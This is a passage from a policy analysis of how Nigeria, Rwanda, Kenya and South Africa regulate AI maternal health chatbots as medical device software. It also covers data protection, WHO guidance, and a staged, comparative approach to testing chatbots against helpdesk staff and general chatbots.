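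NAFDAC's *Guidelines for Registration of Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) in Nigeria* (2024) and Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) use the same four risk categories. For critical conditions, software that only informs care falls into category II, software that drives care falls into category III, and software that diagnoses or treats falls into category IV. A product with several uses takes the highest category that applies, so a pregnancy chatbot that handles everything from nausea to heavy bleeding would probably be in category III, even if most of its conversations were about nausea.

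The status of Kenya's guideline is less clear. The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, reported in April that the Pharmacy and Poisons Board had published it. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) called it a draft that same month, and *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in May that the board was still drafting the rules. Ngugi lists symptom checkers among the tools they cover. The Star reported that most exercise, sleep and nutrition apps would be exempt.

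| | Status | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Device rules apply, but registration of individual products had not begun by September 2025 | Company licence and evidence of safety; higher-risk products also need approval from abroad | Monitor performance and report incidents |
| Kenya | Reports conflict | Proof that the product works in a clinical setting, and representative training data | Continue monitoring |
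| Nigeria | In effect since July 2024 | Registration, with clinical validation in the target population | Reassess the category if the intended purpose changes |
| Rwanda | Effective date of December 2025, but the published copy is unsigned | Registration, with independent test data and a justified sample size | Report serious incidents within 10 days and get approval for major changes |

Rwanda's guidelines come closest to the requirements above. They count an incorrect output that delays care as an adverse event, so a chatbot that wrongly told a mother to wait could trigger a report. Developers must check performance every quarter across groups of users and plan how to return to an earlier version if a new one does worse. The Rwandan guidelines list groups by age, gender, ethnicity and location, while SAHPRA gives sex, age and ethnicity as examples. Neither list includes language, but both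 regulators could easily add it.

Some rules are poorly suited to local chatbots. For products in its two highest risk classes, South Africa asks for earlier approval in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Europe, Japan or the United States, or prequalification by the World Health Organization (WHO). A Durban team with an isiZulu chatbot might therefore have to seek approval first in a country where hardly anyone speaks the language.

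Slow approval can also delay safety fixes. Rwanda allows nine months for a new application and requires approval before any change to the clinical algorithm, which would probably include replacing the underlying model. An operator that found that its chatbot was withdrawing urgent advice might have to wait before switching to a better model. American regulators let developers agree certain future changes with them in advance. SAHPRA was still waiting for international guidance on this approach when it issued its requirements.

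### What about women's data?

All four countries have data protection laws that treat health information as sensitive. In practice, an operator has to tell women what it will do with their messages, have a lawful reason such as consent, and keep the messages secure. SAHPRA requires devices to comply with South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, with informed consent where the law demands it and anonymous data where appropriate. Rwanda FDA asks developers to explain how they handle consent, users' rights, data deletion and data transfers abroad. In Nigeria, data protection comes under the Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023 rather than the device guidelines.

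Kenya's reported rule would be the most restrictive. An official at the Pharmacy and Poisons Board told The Star that developers must show they will store data within Kenya and not share it with third parties. If applied strictly, the rule could exclude a frontier model that an outside company runs abroad. A large open model on a Kenyan server would meet the rule, but the programme would first have to show that it was as safe as the frontier model.

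Privacy and safety can also conflict. Nurses can't look for missed emergencies if the operator deletes every message immediately, and a hospital can't confirm a woman's arrival unless it is allowed to share that information. When a woman joins, the programme should therefore ask for her consent to follow-up in words she understands, and let her refuse without losing the service.

### What WHO recommends

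WHO's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* covers large multimodal models, which can work with text, images and sound. Its non-binding guidance is that governments should use laws and policies to ensure that these models meet ethical and human rights standards, whatever their risk or benefit.

WHO recommends that models in large-scale use undergo mandatory audits by independent third parties, who should publish the results for different kinds of users. Operators should state known risks where people will see them. In some circumstances they may have a duty to suspend a harmful service even if no law requires it.

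WHO also suggests that governments use their buying power where laws or regulators are weak, which could be the quickest route for African programmes. South Africa's health department runs MomConnect and could write all eleven requirements into its contracts without waiting for the regulator to start registering products. PROMPTS's philanthropic funders would also have to insist on them.

A woman harmed by bad advice may not be able to prove which of the model's developer, the operator or the ministry was at fault. WHO suggests considering a fund that pays compensation without proof of fault, as some countries do for vaccine injuries.

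### Would strict rules do more harm than good?

While a chatbot is being tested, women go without it, and some will turn to something worse. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal eClinicalMedicine. Rules based on a product's intended purpose may not cover a general chatbot like this. They could keep a maternal health service with nurses off the market while women ask a general chatbot the same questions and get no follow-up call from a nurse.

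Speakers of small languages could suffer most from a requirement meant to protect them. If a programme needs 300 real emergencies before it can offer isiZulu, the easiest way to comply is to offer only English, which would leave isiZulu speakers with less support.

These are good reasons to apply the requirements in stages. Women can benefit from staff-approved replies while the programme is still collecting emergency cases. In a language with too few cases, an LLM can help interpret the question while clinicians write the replies in advance and nurses handle anything that might be urgent. Some safeguards cost so little that no service should launch without them. These include urgent advice in the woman's own language, a way to reach a person, and an end to pregnancy messages after a loss.

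The limits on missed emergencies are harder to defend as absolute conditions, because nobody has shown that existing care meets them. A fair test would compare the chatbot with what the same women would otherwise do. The programme could first ask women at its clinics what they did the last time a symptom worried them at night. Some will have used a general chatbot, but most women in the region don't use mobile internet, and many will have asked a relative, waited for the clinic to open or done nothing.

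Clinicians could then judge how well the new chatbot, the current helpdesk and a free general chatbot answer the same real questions, without knowing where each answer came from. The scores have to account for delays, so a perfect reply about heavy bleeding that arrives after four hours should count as a missed emergency. The general chatbot should get the questions as the women wrote them, including their spelling and mixed languages. It may do well, since the strongest models outscored local clinicians in Rwanda.

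For women with no other source of advice, the comparison needs a trial in which some clinics get the chatbot before others. If women at the first clinics reach care sooner than women at the others, and the chatbot causes no more false reassurance than it prevents, a regulator could reasonably let it continue with a miss rate of 3%, as long as the operator publishes that rate and has a deadline for reducing it.

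A chatbot that replaces helpdesk staff should recognise emergencies at least as well as they do, in every language they answer in. Being better than no service is not enough, because a woman who joined through a nurse has good reason to trust the service and may text it when she would otherwise have phoned the clinic. If the chatbot does this less well than staff in isiZulu, staff should keep answering messages in isiZulu.
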